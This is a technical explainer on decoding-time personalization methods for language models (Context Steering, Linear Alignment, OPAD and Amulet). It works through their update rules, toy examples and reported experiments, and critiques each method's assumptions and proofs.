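At λ = −1, Llama 2 gives the toddler an ordinary explanation with F = ma. At λ = 0, it compares the law to a secret code and mentions a toy car, and by λ = 3 the answer has become the knee-bouncing performance. Raising λ above 0 mostly changed the tone, since the prompt alone had already simplified the physics.

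Values of λ between −1 and 0 weaken a context without discarding it. He and colleagues found this useful on a task from LaMP, a personalization benchmark, in which the model rewrites a tweet in the style of a user whose past tweets serve as the context. Word overlap with the user's real tweet was 0.40 without the past tweets, 0.39 with them, and 0.42 when they were weakened at λ = −0.5. Amplifying them at λ = 0.2 lowered the overlap to 0.36. The differences are small, but He and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that most of the past tweets had nothing to do with the new one.

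When λ is below −1, the rule pushes the answer away from the context, but this differs from asking for the opposite. With "I am weak in STEM" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) at λ = −3, the answer was a standard textbook explanation, with no sign that it was meant for an expert. He et al. point out that the statement has many opposites, including being average at STEM or good at art, and suggest that the result is something like an average of them.

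The Context Steering paper recommends keeping λ between −4 and 4. Outside that range, the answers began to run words together and include scraps of foreign languages. An answer about chip design at λ = 6, for example, contains "Mechaniast engineer yourselfoot ray happy". The Context Steering rule has no plausibility cut-off, so a high λ will promote rare tokens, just as it promoted "shove" and as the raw log ratio favoured "NetMessage". This can explain the garbled text without rounding errors, although the paper describes it as a numerical problem.

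### What the raters judged

To test whether λ controls personalization, He and colleagues showed 15 people 70 answers to requests of the form "I like comedy movies, tell me about Blade Runner 2049". The answers covered 14 film-genre pairings, each at λ = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, in shuffled order. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how personalized it was. Ratings rose with λ; the rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean a perfectly consistent ordering.

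The instructions told participants to judge only whether an answer was personalized and to ignore whether it was factually correct. Participants had also seen an example of a personalized answer, which pointed out psychological themes in Harry Potter. The study therefore shows that people can see more of the preference in the text as λ rises, much as the Bayesian reading predicts, but not that they would rather receive such an answer. The pairings were deliberately poor matches, and at λ = 3 the model's answer described "comedic relief" in a grim science-fiction film. A comedy fan deciding what to watch might be better served by the answer at λ = 1, which makes clear that the film is not a comedy.

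LLM judges were less dependable than the human raters. GPT-3.5 gave nearly 80% of the answers a 3 or a 4, and its scores did not clearly rise with λ. GPT-4 did better when it compared answers in pairs, agreeing with people up to 68% of the time, or 77% after tie-breaking. He et al. then used such comparisons to test Context Steering against two kinds of prompting. Repeatedly asking the model to "make it more personalized for me" also reliably increased personalization, though each extra round takes more computation. Giving the model one worked example sometimes reduced personalization.

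Separate tests measured whether steering harmed accuracy and writing. On multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3, even when the context was the sentence "Math is not real". Unlike the comedy requests, none of these contexts gave the model a reason to distort the facts to suit the user, so the test probably understates the risk. In the writing test, which only went up to λ = 1, a measure of how well a text stays on topic fell from 0.698 at λ = 0 to 0.669 at λ = 1 for news articles and hardly changed for encyclopedia entries.

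### Running the rule backwards

The same rule can estimate how strongly an existing text reflects a context. The program tries several values of λ, calculates the text's probability under each, and picks the value that gives the highest probability. If the text were the single word "shove" in the box example, its probability would be 0.10 at λ = −1, 0.20 at 0, 0.33 at 1 and 0.70 at 4, so the estimate would be high. For "force", the probability would fall from 0.60 to 0.02 over the same values, so the estimate would be −1.

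He and colleagues found that a single context works poorly as a measure. "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes all talk of science more likely, including expert talk, because it brings up the subject. They therefore contrasted it with "I am of high STEM proficiency", which cancels the shared topic much as Sanchez and colleagues' default system message does. Even then, texts written for "I am a toddler" scored as less suited to beginners than expected, and their style was so unlike either comparison that the estimate meant little. The ordinary forward rule has the same weakness, since amplifying a sentence about low proficiency also amplifies its topic.

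He and colleagues estimated how strongly hateful tweets imply a stereotype. Their rankings matched three people's ratings better than GPT-3.5's did. In a second task, the program had to choose which of two or three stereotypes a tweet implied. It was right 82% of the time for tweets about Black people, compared with 50% for a language model asked directly. The figures were 47% and 37% for immigrants, and 60.5% and 62% for Muslims. Only the result for tweets about Black people is a clear improvement. People matched the dataset's labels just 63% of the time for tweets about Muslims, so the labels are partly a matter of opinion.

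### Amplifying fairness, and prejudice

The context does not have to describe the user. Work by He and colleagues also amplified the influence of sentences such as "All people should be treated equally regardless of age" and tested the effect on BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose social bias. One question describes a grandson and a grandfather and asks which of them was uncomfortable using a phone. The text doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". As λ rose, two models gave that answer more often and showed less bias on most topics.

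BBQ also has versions in which the text settles the question, and the equality sentence lowered accuracy on them. He and colleagues suggest that the sentence may have obscured the relevant details. A simpler explanation, based on the log ratio, is that a reminder about equal treatment makes "unknown" more likely, and amplification raises its probability further whether or not it is correct. In another test, Llama 2 had to link names with topics such as management and home. Refusals generally became more common as λ increased, so some of the reduction in bias came from declining to answer.

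Amplifying a different context brought out prejudice. He et al. asked about Newton's second law with the context "I am a white person interested in science", then again with "black" in place of "white". Up to λ = 0, both answers were routine explanations. At λ = 3, the white user's example involved pushing a toy car, while the Black user's example described a police officer running to stop them and calculated the force required. These are single answers from an old model, so they can't establish how often this happens, but they show that raising λ strengthens whatever a model associates with a person, including associations the person would find insulting.

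### Limits of the method

He and colleagues consider composability the main limitation of their method, since it is unclear how to make several pieces of context guide different parts of an answer. In an appendix, they give each of two contexts its own strength, λ, and add both influences to the unprompted logits. When they asked for somewhere to visit in Tokyo and set both strengths to 1, the answer reflected "I am hungry" but showed little sign of "I am feeling adventurous". When the contexts were contradictory wishes about working late and seeing family, the highest settings produced a garbled sentence.

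They also expect the effect to fade over long inputs. Moving the context around within a 22-sentence passage made little difference, but that passage is far shorter than the conversations in which models lose track of preferences. If a distant preference barely changes p_c, the log ratio is close to zero, and multiplying it will mostly amplify noise. The user or developer must also mark which part of the input is the context so that the program can leave it out of the second run.

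Users have to choose λ. He et al. say the right value depends on the situation and the task, and advise starting from the fixed points at −1 and 0. Linear Alignment and OPAD, a later decoding method, use the same contrast but treat the size of the change as an optimisation problem.

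## How do Linear Alignment and OPAD turn that signal into an optimisation problem?

Linear Alignment and OPAD derive rules similar to Context Steering's by finding the next-token distribution that would serve the user best without straying too far from what the model would otherwise write. This optimisation problem has an exact solution, which justifies the form of the rule. Nobody has measured the user's satisfaction, so the methods use a proxy for it, and that justification is only as good as the proxy and the measure of what counts as straying too far.

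### Linear Alignment: walk uphill, but only so far

Gao and colleagues keep RLHF's goal of earning high reward while staying close to the original model, but without the training. Since users see only the output, a program could look for the best output directly, at one position in one answer, without changing the weights.

At each position, a value function Q gives the total reward to expect from a given output, including everything still to come in the answer. The program wants the output μ with the highest value whose distance D from the original output μ_0 stays within a limit δ:

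maximise Q(μ) subject to D(μ, μ_0) ≤ δ

Here μ is a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary.

Nobody knows Q, and it may curve in complicated ways. Linear Alignment therefore replaces it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which is a straight-line approximation around the starting point:

Q(μ) ≈ Q(μ_0) + g · (μ − μ_0)

The gradient g has one entry per token, which gives how quickly the expected reward rises as that token's number increases. Moving the numbers in the direction of g raises the expected reward fastest. If the slope is treated as constant, the reward keeps rising in that direction without reaching a maximum, so the distance limit determines how far the numbers move.

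For that limit, Gao and colleagues assume that acceptable outputs cluster around the original one, for instance in a bell curve, and rule out any output that is too improbable under that curve. With a bell curve, this amounts to a maximum straight-line distance, and the best output is

μ* = μ_0 + s · g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by it leaves a direction of length 1, and s is the length of the step. The derivation allows other measures of distance too, but only this one makes the change proportional to the gradient.

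The limit δ is supposed to determine s. A looser limit should allow a longer step, but the published formula inverts the relevant fraction, so a looser limit would shorten it. The formula also contains a sum over all possible outputs, which is impractical to compute. Gao and colleagues therefore set s by hand, and the error does not affect their experiments. The optimisation gives the direction of the step, but someone still has to choose its length, as in Context Steering.

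### Self-contrastive decoding supplies the slope

Linear Alignment has no trained reward model to compute the gradient from, so it estimates the gradient by self-contrastive decoding. This method compares the same model's output with and without the preference text.

The argument for this estimate has three steps. It takes the model's own output under a stated preference as the score for that preference, an idea borrowed from *Direct Preference Optimization*. It then sets the gradient equal to the output under the user's preference minus the output under other preferences, averaged over all the preferences a user might have had. Finally, it replaces that average with the model's output when no preference is stated:

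g = output with the preference − output without it

The middle step assumes by definition that the preference text moves the model in the direction that increases the user's satisfaction. This seems reasonable, but the derivation doesn't prove it.

The last step would be correct for a perfectly consistent probability model, in which not knowing the preference is the same as averaging over every possible preference. A chatbot's default answer isn't necessarily such an average. For example, the 21 models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested leaned secular. If a user's taste matches the default, the preference text changes little and g is small, but if it is far from the default, g also includes the distance between the default and the average user.

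The procedure uses the same two passes as Context Steering, but it divides the difference between their outputs by its length and multiplies the result by s before adding it to the original output.

### The starting point and the units

The published algorithm computes the output with and without the preference, but its next step, "update token logits", doesn't specify which of the two sets to update. In the derivation, μ_0 is the model's output before any alignment, which implies the unprompted distribution, p_0. In the Amulet paper, Zhang and colleagues also describe Linear Alignment as a linear update of the original model's logits.

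A step of the same size has a stronger effect from p_c, the prompted distribution, than from p_0. In the invented example about moving a heavier box, the preference changes the log probabilities of "force", "push" and "shove" by −0.41, +0.29 and +0.69. As a vector, these changes have length 0.85, so a step of 0.85 from p_0 lands on p_c, and a shorter step has less effect than stating the preference in the prompt. A step of 2 from p_0 gives "force" 18%, "push" 44% and "shove" 38%, the same result as Context Steering at a strength of about 1.3. The same step from p_c would match a strength of about 2.3 and give "shove" 52%.

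It also matters whether the change is measured in probabilities or logits. The paper calls μ an output distribution in some places and a set of logits in others, but the algorithm updates logits. Suppose the preference text raises a nonsense token from one chance in a billion to one in ten million. The change in probability is negligible, but the change in logits is 4.6, almost seven times the change for "shove". A true gradient with respect to the logits would have a tiny entry for this token, because raising the logit of a token that almost never appears barely changes the expected reward. The self-contrastive estimate isn't weighted by probability in this way, so it can promote the kind of rare token that made Li and colleagues add a cut-off to contrastive decoding.

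Dividing by the length gives every position a step of the same size, however much the preference matters there, whereas Context Steering's steps vary in size. Halfway through the word "acceleration", the difference between the model's two runs might have length 0.05, and a step of 2 would magnify it 40 times. At the start of an answer, where the preference usually matters most, the same step might magnify the difference only slightly or even shrink it. The benefit is that no token's logit can move by more than s.

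### Helpfulness as a general preference

Gao and colleagues first tested the method on a preference that nearly everyone shares. They gave Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, another small open model from 2023, a list of principles such as avoiding factual errors, refusing risky requests with an explanation, and adding useful background. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the resulting answers with those of the unmodified models, judging each pair in both orders.

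On Vicuna, Linear Alignment won 40.9% of comparisons, lost 19.0% and tied the rest. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, won 32.4% and lost 16.8% after training on 161,000 human comparisons. Drawing 50 answers and keeping the one that a trained reward model scored highest won 48.6%, more than either method. On Mistral, Linear Alignment and PPO performed about equally well. In direct comparisons on Vicuna, human raters preferred Linear Alignment to PPO by 34% to 27% and to the best of 50 by 36% to 33%.

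Matching RLHF on this test is less impressive than it sounds, because PPO and *Direct Preference Optimization* were learning from comparisons between answers worse than the models' own. Gao and colleagues note that both models already wrote much better answers than the ones annotators had preferred in the training data.

The unmodified model never saw the principles, so these comparisons also mix the effect of the decoding method with the effect of putting the principles in the prompt. An appendix separates the two by testing a plain preference prompt against the same unmodified models. The table gives wins and losses for some of the models.

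| Model | Prompt alone: wins / losses | Linear Alignment: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 4B | 41% / 22% | 47% / 21% |
| Vicuna 7B | 31% / 16% | 41% / 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% / 17% | 37% / 18% |
| Qwen 14B | 20% / 16% | 41% / 10% |
| Qwen 72B | 16% / 15% | 32% / 14% |

Much of the gain on the smallest model came from the prompt. On Qwen 72B the prompt produced almost no gain, probably because the principles described what the model already did, yet amplification still produced a clear one. Gao and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit less. That is roughly true relative to the unmodified model, but the advantage over prompting alone did not shrink with size. Measured as wins minus losses, it was 7 to 9 points for the models of up to 7 billion weights and 17 for Qwen 72B. This evidence is indirect, because the prompt and Linear Alignment were never compared directly, and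 all of these models are more than two years old.

When the preference text contains several instructions, an answer under Linear Alignment can reflect more than one of them. In one published example, the principles asked the model to refuse risky requests but also to keep trying to resolve the user's problem. A user asked for a business executive's home address, and the PPO-trained Vicuna supplied an address. Under Linear Alignment, the model declined, then listed steps for finding the address through a state business registry.

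Following the principles more strongly could also hurt performance on tasks they were not written for. With the same text in place, Mistral's score fell from 51.1 to 41.7 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, but barely changed on school mathematics problems.

### Personal Preference Eval

To test individual preferences, Gao and colleagues built a set of 536 multiple-choice questions on technology, daily life, careers, health and diet. They started from 60 real questions and wrote four contrasting user descriptions for each. They then had GPT-4 generate more questions, descriptions and answers in the same pattern, and removed near-duplicates.

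One question is about the best exercises for a quick morning workout. The four possible users are a busy professional who wants high-intensity training, a yoga enthusiast, someone who prefers low-impact exercise, and a runner. Each has a matching answer, such as burpees and squat jumps for the professional. The model receives a randomly chosen user's description in the system message and must choose among the four answers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

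Linear Alignment raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 66.1% to 77.2% and Vicuna 7B's from 57.1% to 67.0%. The gains were smaller for two Llama 2 chat models trained with RLHF, at 3.3 points for the 7B model and 4.6 for the 13B. GPT-4 scored 91.1% without help, though it had also written most of the questions and answers. The only decline on any topic was 2 points, or one question, for Llama 2 13B on technology.

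The gain for Mistral is large, but the multiple-choice format suits the method unusually well. A model may favour one option regardless of who is asking, either because that answer is the most conventional or because the model tends to choose the first letter. The unprompted run has the same bias, so subtracting it leaves mainly the effect of the user description. The test shows that the contrast helps a model choose the answer that fits a person. Writing such an answer is a different task because the model must produce hundreds of tokens, and an exaggerated early word can affect the rest.

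### OPAD's proposition

*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (OPAD; Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "principle" for what is here called a preference prompt. OPAD assumes that the model already knows enough to give the answer the user wants, but follows the principle only partly when it is merely stated. According to the paper, a model that lacks this knowledge needs training.

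Ideally, one would bring the prompted distribution p_c as close as possible to p_user, the distribution of answers the user would really want, by minimising KL(p_user ‖ p_c). But p_user is unknown. OPAD's Proposition 1 offers a substitute that requires only the model's own outputs:

maximise KL(p_c ‖ p_0)

Moving the prompted model away from the unprompted one is a proxy for moving it towards what the user wants. The proposition requires that the unprompted model match the user's preferences poorly, that the principle match them well, and that the unprompted model can produce every answer the prompted one can.

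The proof is verbal and contains no inequality linking the two divergences. Taken literally, the proposition fails, because if p_c can be any distribution, the one furthest from p_0 puts all its probability on the token least likely under the unprompted model. That token doesn't depend on the user's preference, and in a real vocabulary it would be nonsense.

The claim still fails when the search is restricted to amplified versions of the prompt, as the box example shows. Suppose the ideal word for the toddler is "force" 20% of the time, "push" 60% and "shove" 20%. The preference text moves the probabilities of all three words in the right direction. Now suppose a nursery teacher mentions toddlers in her question but wants an explanation for herself, so her ideal is 80%, 15% and 5%. In the table, a smaller KL(p_user ‖ q) means a better match.

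| Distribution q | Divergence from p_0 | Gap to the toddler's ideal | Gap to the teacher's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, p_0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Prompted, p_c | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| γ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| γ = 4 | 1.29 | 0.70 | 2.84 |

The divergence from p_0 increases with each row of the table. The toddler's gap narrows at first, but by γ = 4 it is twice as large as with no preference. For the teacher, every increase in γ makes the match worse.

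Calculus shows that raising γ slightly narrows the gap only if the tokens the user wants have a higher average log ratio than the tokens the steered model is already producing. The toddler's ideal words have an average log ratio of 0.23. Under p_c the average is 0.09, so some amplification helps. At γ = 1 the average is 0.27, which is too high, and the best γ is just under 0.8. The teacher's ideal words average −0.25, so any amplification widens the gap for her. Checking this condition requires p_user, which a program does not have.

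### How far the three conditions hold

Zhu and colleagues accept that the unprompted model may already suit the goal of general helpfulness, because instruction training has moved it in that direction. They argue that a carefully written principle can still make the goal clearer to the model. OPAD's advantage over plain prompting was smaller on general helpfulness than on role-playing, which fits their concession about instruction training. Gao and colleagues' result with Qwen 72B is some evidence the other way, because amplification improved a model that seemed to need little improvement.

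Even when the unprompted model is a poor match, distance from it is a weak guide to what the user wants. An answer can differ from a dull textbook explanation by being playful, rude or written in another language. Only the principle distinguishes between these, so the most important condition is that the principle agrees with what the user wants.

That condition assumes much of what the proposition is meant to establish. If the principle pushes answers in the wrong direction, the program cannot detect this, because its only evidence about the user comes from the same text. The teacher's case and the police officer in Context Steering's answer to the Black user are both examples. A plain prompt can also go wrong, but amplification makes the error larger. A developer could first check a few ordinary prompted answers and use a high strength only if they move in the right direction.

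The condition about allowed answers holds almost automatically, since the softmax gives every token some probability. This condition keeps the divergence finite. The proof also relies on it to filter out irrelevant answers, but the condition rules out no answers when both distributions allow every token.

### The two-step reward and its update

OPAD never carries out the maximisation in Proposition 1. Since that divergence is an average of log ratios, Zhu and colleagues take the log ratio as their surrogate reward, a score computed from the model's own probabilities. The reward for a candidate token a adds the log ratios of two tokens:

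r(a) = d(a) + d(previous token)

They include the previous token because words in a sentence depend on one another. OPAD then looks for the distribution q that maximises the average reward minus β times KL(q ‖ p_c). This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with p_c as the reference model, so it has the same kind of solution:

q(a) = p_c(a) · exp( r(a) / β ) / Z

As β grows, the answer returns to ordinary prompting, with the preference still in force. A low β allows the reward to dominate.

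The previous token is already fixed when the program chooses the next one, so its log ratio is the same for every candidate and Z cancels it, leaving Context Steering's rule with γ = 1/β. In OPAD's experiments, Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so the one-step and two-step rewards should have produced identical answers. Yet against a plain prompt on Vicuna, the one-step reward won 30.3% of comparisons and lost 22.3%, while the two-step reward won 35.8% and lost 23.5%. On Mistral, the two-step reward raised wins from 30.3% to 38.3%, with almost no change in losses. An inconsistent judge could explain some of the difference, but the program may also have computed something other than the published formula. Looking back over three or four tokens, with less weight on earlier ones, brought no further gain.

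OPAD also applies its reward one token at a time, without looking ahead, although the proposition concerns whole answers. PrefReward, a method from 2026, instead uses a divergence to rank whole answers. Ranking can't push a rare token into the text because it leaves each answer as the model wrote it, but it also limits the choice to answers the model has already produced.

The evidence that log ratios can score whole answers is stronger when the difference in probabilities comes from training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) compares a model's probabilities before and after alignment training, and reports a strong linear correlation between the log ratio and the scores of an explicit reward model. That model was trained on preference data, whereas OPAD only adds a sentence about the user to the prompt, so the correlation may be much weaker for OPAD.

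### Turning β down

Zhu and colleagues tested three values of β on role-playing tasks. They used principles to tell the model to answer like an experienced researcher, a corporate manager, a charming poet or a witty talk-show host, and to remember that it was no longer an AI. The judge was told to choose the answer that better fitted the role.

| β | Equivalent γ | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
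| 2 | 0.5 | 55.5% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 57.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 39.0% | 48.8% |

The results table does not list the opponent. It was probably a plain preference prompt on Vicuna 7B, because another table shows OPAD with 56.0% wins and 7.5% losses against that prompt, almost the same as the figures at β = 2.

Lowering β from 2 to 1 added hardly any wins and more than doubled the losses. At β = 0.5, OPAD lost more often than it won. The divergence from p_0 grows each time β is lowered, so Proposition 1 would predict steady improvement. The judge also assessed only how well the answer fitted the role, which should favour exaggeration. If the opponent was the plain prompt, setting β to 0.5 made the role-playing itself worse.

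This seems to conflict with the human ratings of Context Steering, which kept rising up to a strength of 3, but those raters judged only how personalized an answer was. The prompts were also very different, since "I like comedy movies" is a mild hint, while OPAD's principles are several sentences of detailed instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that log ratios were more widely spread for the role-playing principles than for general helpfulness, so the same β caused a larger change. They set β to 2 for personalized tasks and 1 for general ones. A setting that works for one preference may therefore be too strong for another, even on the same model.

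They also acknowledge that following a principle strictly can make answers formulaic or rigid. This is consistent with the log ratio's tendency to favour words that signal a preference without helping to satisfy it. For example, a model asked to write like a poet can earn the reward repeatedly by using conspicuously poetic words.

In a measurement on Mistral, OPAD moved the next-token distribution much further from the base model than PPO training did, especially near the start of an answer. Zhu and colleagues count this as a strength and suggest that OPAD can address shortcomings that RLHF leaves. But the results at β = 0.5 show that a larger shift can be worse, so the size of the shift alone does not show that OPAD works better.

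### Does Linear Alignment need gentle prompts?

Zhu and colleagues object that Linear Alignment's straight-line approximation is accurate only near its starting point. They argue that the preference text must therefore be "subtle", because a strong instruction changes the output too much and gives a poor estimate of the gradient. They suggest this as one possible reason OPAD did better than Linear Alignment on personalized tasks.

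The objection about Taylor expansions is correct, and OPAD avoids that approximation because its update solves its own objective exactly. But the objection is less convincing as an explanation of the results. Linear Alignment divides the difference between the two outputs by its length, so a stronger prompt can change only the direction of the step, not its length. OPAD gets its direction from the same two distributions, so if a forceful prompt makes their difference a misleading guide to what the user wants, OPAD's reward will be misleading too. Zhu and colleagues warn that their reward may work poorly when the prompted and unprompted distributions have little overlap, which is the situation a forceful prompt creates.

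The fixed step suggests another explanation. A detailed role description can change the logits a great deal, so a step that suits a mild preference may cover only part of the distance from p_0 to p_c. Linear Alignment would then steer less than a plain prompt at the positions where the role matters most, while OPAD's change would grow with the log ratio. This explanation depends on where the released program starts and on the step length used in the comparison. Testing both methods on mild and forceful versions of the same preference, with the step length adjusted for each, would help separate the two explanations.

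Zhang and colleagues consider Linear Alignment's single update too basic to approximate a user's preferences well. Their method, Amulet, updates the distribution for each token many times before choosing the token.

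## What does Amulet's repeated updating of each token's probabilities do?

### Learning one round at a time

Amulet takes its repeated updates from online learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions made in rounds. In each round, the learner makes a choice, sees the result, and adjusts before the next. For example, a commuter might pick one of two routes every morning and find out afterwards how long each would have taken. The usual measure of success is regret, which here is the extra time she spent compared with always taking whichever single route was faster overall.

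An obvious strategy, follow the leader, can do worse than staying on one route. It means taking whichever route has the better total so far. Suppose route A saves half a minute on the first day, and after that B saves a minute on even days and A saves a minute on odd days. The lead then changes daily, so from the second day on the commuter always takes the route that saves nothing, whereas staying on either route would have saved her a minute every other day.

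Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) dampens these swings. The learner chooses probabilities for the options instead of a single option, and maximises the total past reward minus 1/η times a penalty for extreme choices. The learning rate η sets how strongly the learner reacts, so with a small η, half a minute's lead tips the commuter only slightly towards route A. If the penalty is the KL divergence from an even split, the solution multiplies each option's probability by e raised to η times its total reward, the same form as the RLHF solution. *It's All Connected* (2025) notes that FTRL includes online gradient descent as a special case.

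### Each token as its own problem

In Amulet, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, the options are the tokens in the vocabulary. The rounds are iterations that all take place before the program picks a single token. The program starts from the prompted distribution, so π_1 = p_c, and at iteration t it gives each token a utility:

u_t(a) = α · ( log π_t(a) − log p_0(a) )

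Here π_t is the current distribution and α is a scaling factor. In the first iteration the utility is simply α times the log ratio d. The next distribution is the π that maximises

Σ_i [ average of u_i under π − λ · KL(π ‖ p_c) ] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

where i runs from 1 to t. The penalty with weight λ (unrelated to the λ in Context Steering) keeps π near the prompted distribution. It counts once per iteration, so it grows along with the accumulated utility. The last term penalises any departure from the previous iterate, which limits the size of a single update.

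The problem has an exact solution:

log π_{t+1}(a) = [ η · Σ_i u_i(a) + tλη · log p_c(a) + log π_t(a) ] / (tλη + 1) + constant

In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues call this formula their main contribution. Without it, the program would have to solve an optimisation problem numerically at every iteration for every token. Luo and colleagues restate the result and show that the solution is unique. The program runs the language model only twice per token, and the iterations are arithmetic on the two resulting lists of probabilities.

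### One token, step by step

The toddler's sentence from earlier was "To move a heavier box, you need a bigger". With the default settings α = λ = 2 and η = 10, doubling the log ratios gives first utilities of −0.81 for "force", +0.58 for "push" and +1.39 for "shove".

For "shove", the formula gives (10 × 1.39 + 21 × log 0.2) / 21, which is log 0.2 + 0.66. Before normalisation, the update multiplies the probability of "shove" by 1.94, that of "push" by 1.32 and that of "force" by 0.68. After normalisation, "shove" has a probability of 0.327.

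The program then recalculates the utilities from the new distribution. The utility of "shove" rises from 1.39 to 2 × log(0.327 / 0.10), or 2.37, only because the program has just made the word more likely. The program adds the new utilities to the old ones, updates the distribution again, and repeats these steps until it reaches π_T, where T is the chosen number of iterations. It picks a token from π_T, adds it to the answer and starts again at the next position.

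| Distribution | force | push | shove |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_1 (prompted) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| π_2 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| π_3 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| π_20 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| π_60 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| π_100 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each update adds another multiple of d to log p_c, so successive updates give the same token probabilities as Context Steering with increasing strength.

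### In what sense is this online?

Amulet's only inputs are the distributions p_0 and p_c, which are both fixed before the first update. No new information enters between iterations, because the user gives no feedback and the model doesn't run again. Given the settings, these two distributions completely determine the result.

*CoSteer* (2025), which adapts Amulet's method, describes online learning as updating on "newly observed utility signals". Amulet computes new utilities at each iteration, but from its own previous output, so "online" describes the form of the update rule. FTRL usually guarantees low regret, but that would be little evidence about the user here, since it would only mean that no fixed distribution scores much better on utilities Amulet generated itself.

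Amulet also adapts in real time in a looser sense. A user can change the preference prompt between questions, and the next answer will reflect the change without retraining, as it would with an ordinary prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that the utility could come from human interaction or feedback from the environment, and the update formula allows this, but their experiments use only the log ratio.

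In CoSteer, the signal comes from a small model on the user's own device that reads the private context. Its log ratio steers a larger model in the cloud, which never sees that context. CoSteer adds this fixed signal to the Amulet-style utility at each of 20 iterations, again with no feedback from the user. Removing the Amulet-style term lowered a word-overlap score against real abstracts from 23.6 to 21.8, but only from 12.4 to 12.3 on a second writing task. Even the larger drop doesn't show that recalculating the utility helps, because removing the term also weakens the steering.

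### The convergence claim

Zhang and colleagues state that the distribution converges at a linear rate, meaning that each update shrinks the remaining gap by at least a fixed factor. Their proof takes α = 1 and arrives at

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηλ − η) · KL(π* ‖ π_t)

on the condition that the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1. Here π* is the best distribution according to the surrogate utility and its penalty. Even if the proof were sound, it would not show that the answers get closer to what the user wants.

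The experiments used settings that don't meet the condition. At λ = 2, the condition requires η to be below one third, but the smallest η that Zhang and colleagues tested was 2. With λ = 2 and η = 10, the factor is 1 − 20 − 10 = −29, which makes the bound negative, and a divergence can't be negative. The proof also doesn't cover the default α of 2.

The proof has a deeper problem, which is that one step requires diminishing returns, meaning that a token's utility does not rise as the token becomes more likely. Amulet's utility does rise, as it did for "shove", so the bound can fail even when its condition holds. With α = 1, λ = 2 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.7, so the first update should remove at least 30% of the divergence, but in the box example it removes 16%.

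It is easy to check directly whether the default settings converge. If the updates came to rest at some distribution π that still gave every token a chance, the pull of the utility would balance the pull of the penalty:

λ · ( log π − log p_c ) = α · ( log π − log p_0 ) + constant

When α equals λ, the log π terms cancel, leaving log p_c = log p_0 + constant, which is true only if the preference text changes nothing. Otherwise the updates have no fixed point, and probability keeps moving, ever more slowly, towards the token with the highest log ratio. At the default settings, the number of iterations, T, is therefore another control over steering strength, and raising it does not bring the program closer to a settled answer.

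### How many iterations, and how strong a penalty?

Zhang and colleagues tried 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 iterations on the questions from Personal Preference Eval, with four models and several one-word preferences such as "creative" and "concise". They scored the answers with a trained reward model and, separately, with comparisons by GPT-4o. The biggest gain came between 0 and 20 iterations. Most runs scored highest between 40 and 80 iterations, then declined.

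They suggest that too many iterations overfit a utility that only approximates the user's real preference. The box example fits both this explanation and the timing. The first 20 iterations raise the probability of "shove" from 20% to 66%, and the next 40 add only 10 percentage points. Late iterations mostly concentrate the answer further on the tokens that most strongly signal the preference.

One published example shows what such concentration can look like. Asked for a verbose answer about avoiding travel scams, Llama 3.1 8B under Amulet addressed "peripatetic individuals" and described an "incessant and unwavelmable task". Zhang and colleagues present the answer as a success, and it is verbose. But "unwavelmable" isn't a word, and Amulet, like Context Steering, has no plausibility cut-off.

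The Amulet paper chose the other settings by varying one at a time on a single combination: Llama 3.1 8B, the preference "creative", and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. As η rose from 2 to 20, the score climbed sharply, then fell slightly and levelled off. It levelled off because the penalty for leaving the previous iterate, which has weight 1/η, becomes small next to the penalty for leaving p_c, which has weight tλ. At η = 10 and λ = 2, these weights are 0.1 and 2 in the first update, and the first penalty's share shrinks in later updates, so raising η further changes almost nothing.

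As either α or λ increased, the score rose quickly until the parameter reached 2, fell between 2 and 4, and then stabilised. Raising α past 2 probably steers too much and raising λ past 2 too little, because α pushes the distribution away from p_c while λ holds it back. When α is larger than λ, the push outgrows the penalty and the steering soon becomes extreme. With α = 2 and λ = 1, "shove" has nearly all the probability after 60 iterations. When λ is larger, the updates converge, and with α = 2 and λ = 4 "shove" levels off at 33%.

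The default of 2 for both is on the boundary between settling and running away. It worked best for Llama 3.1 8B on one preference, and Zhang and colleagues used it for every other model and preference. Amulet also did best on Llama 3.1 8B in their main comparison, which may be partly because the settings were chosen on that model.

### Small and large models

A separate test on Personal Preference Eval covered models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. The table shows the reward model's scores averaged over four preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting). The row for Llama 2 7B comes from the main experiment, which used the same questions.

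| Model | No preference | Preference prompt | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

On Qwen2 0.5B, Amulet scored below the plain prompt for the "creative" and "verbose" preferences. A model this small probably follows instructions too poorly to give a useful log ratio. Zhang and colleagues say that the prompt has to improve the answers somewhat before Amulet can amplify the improvement.

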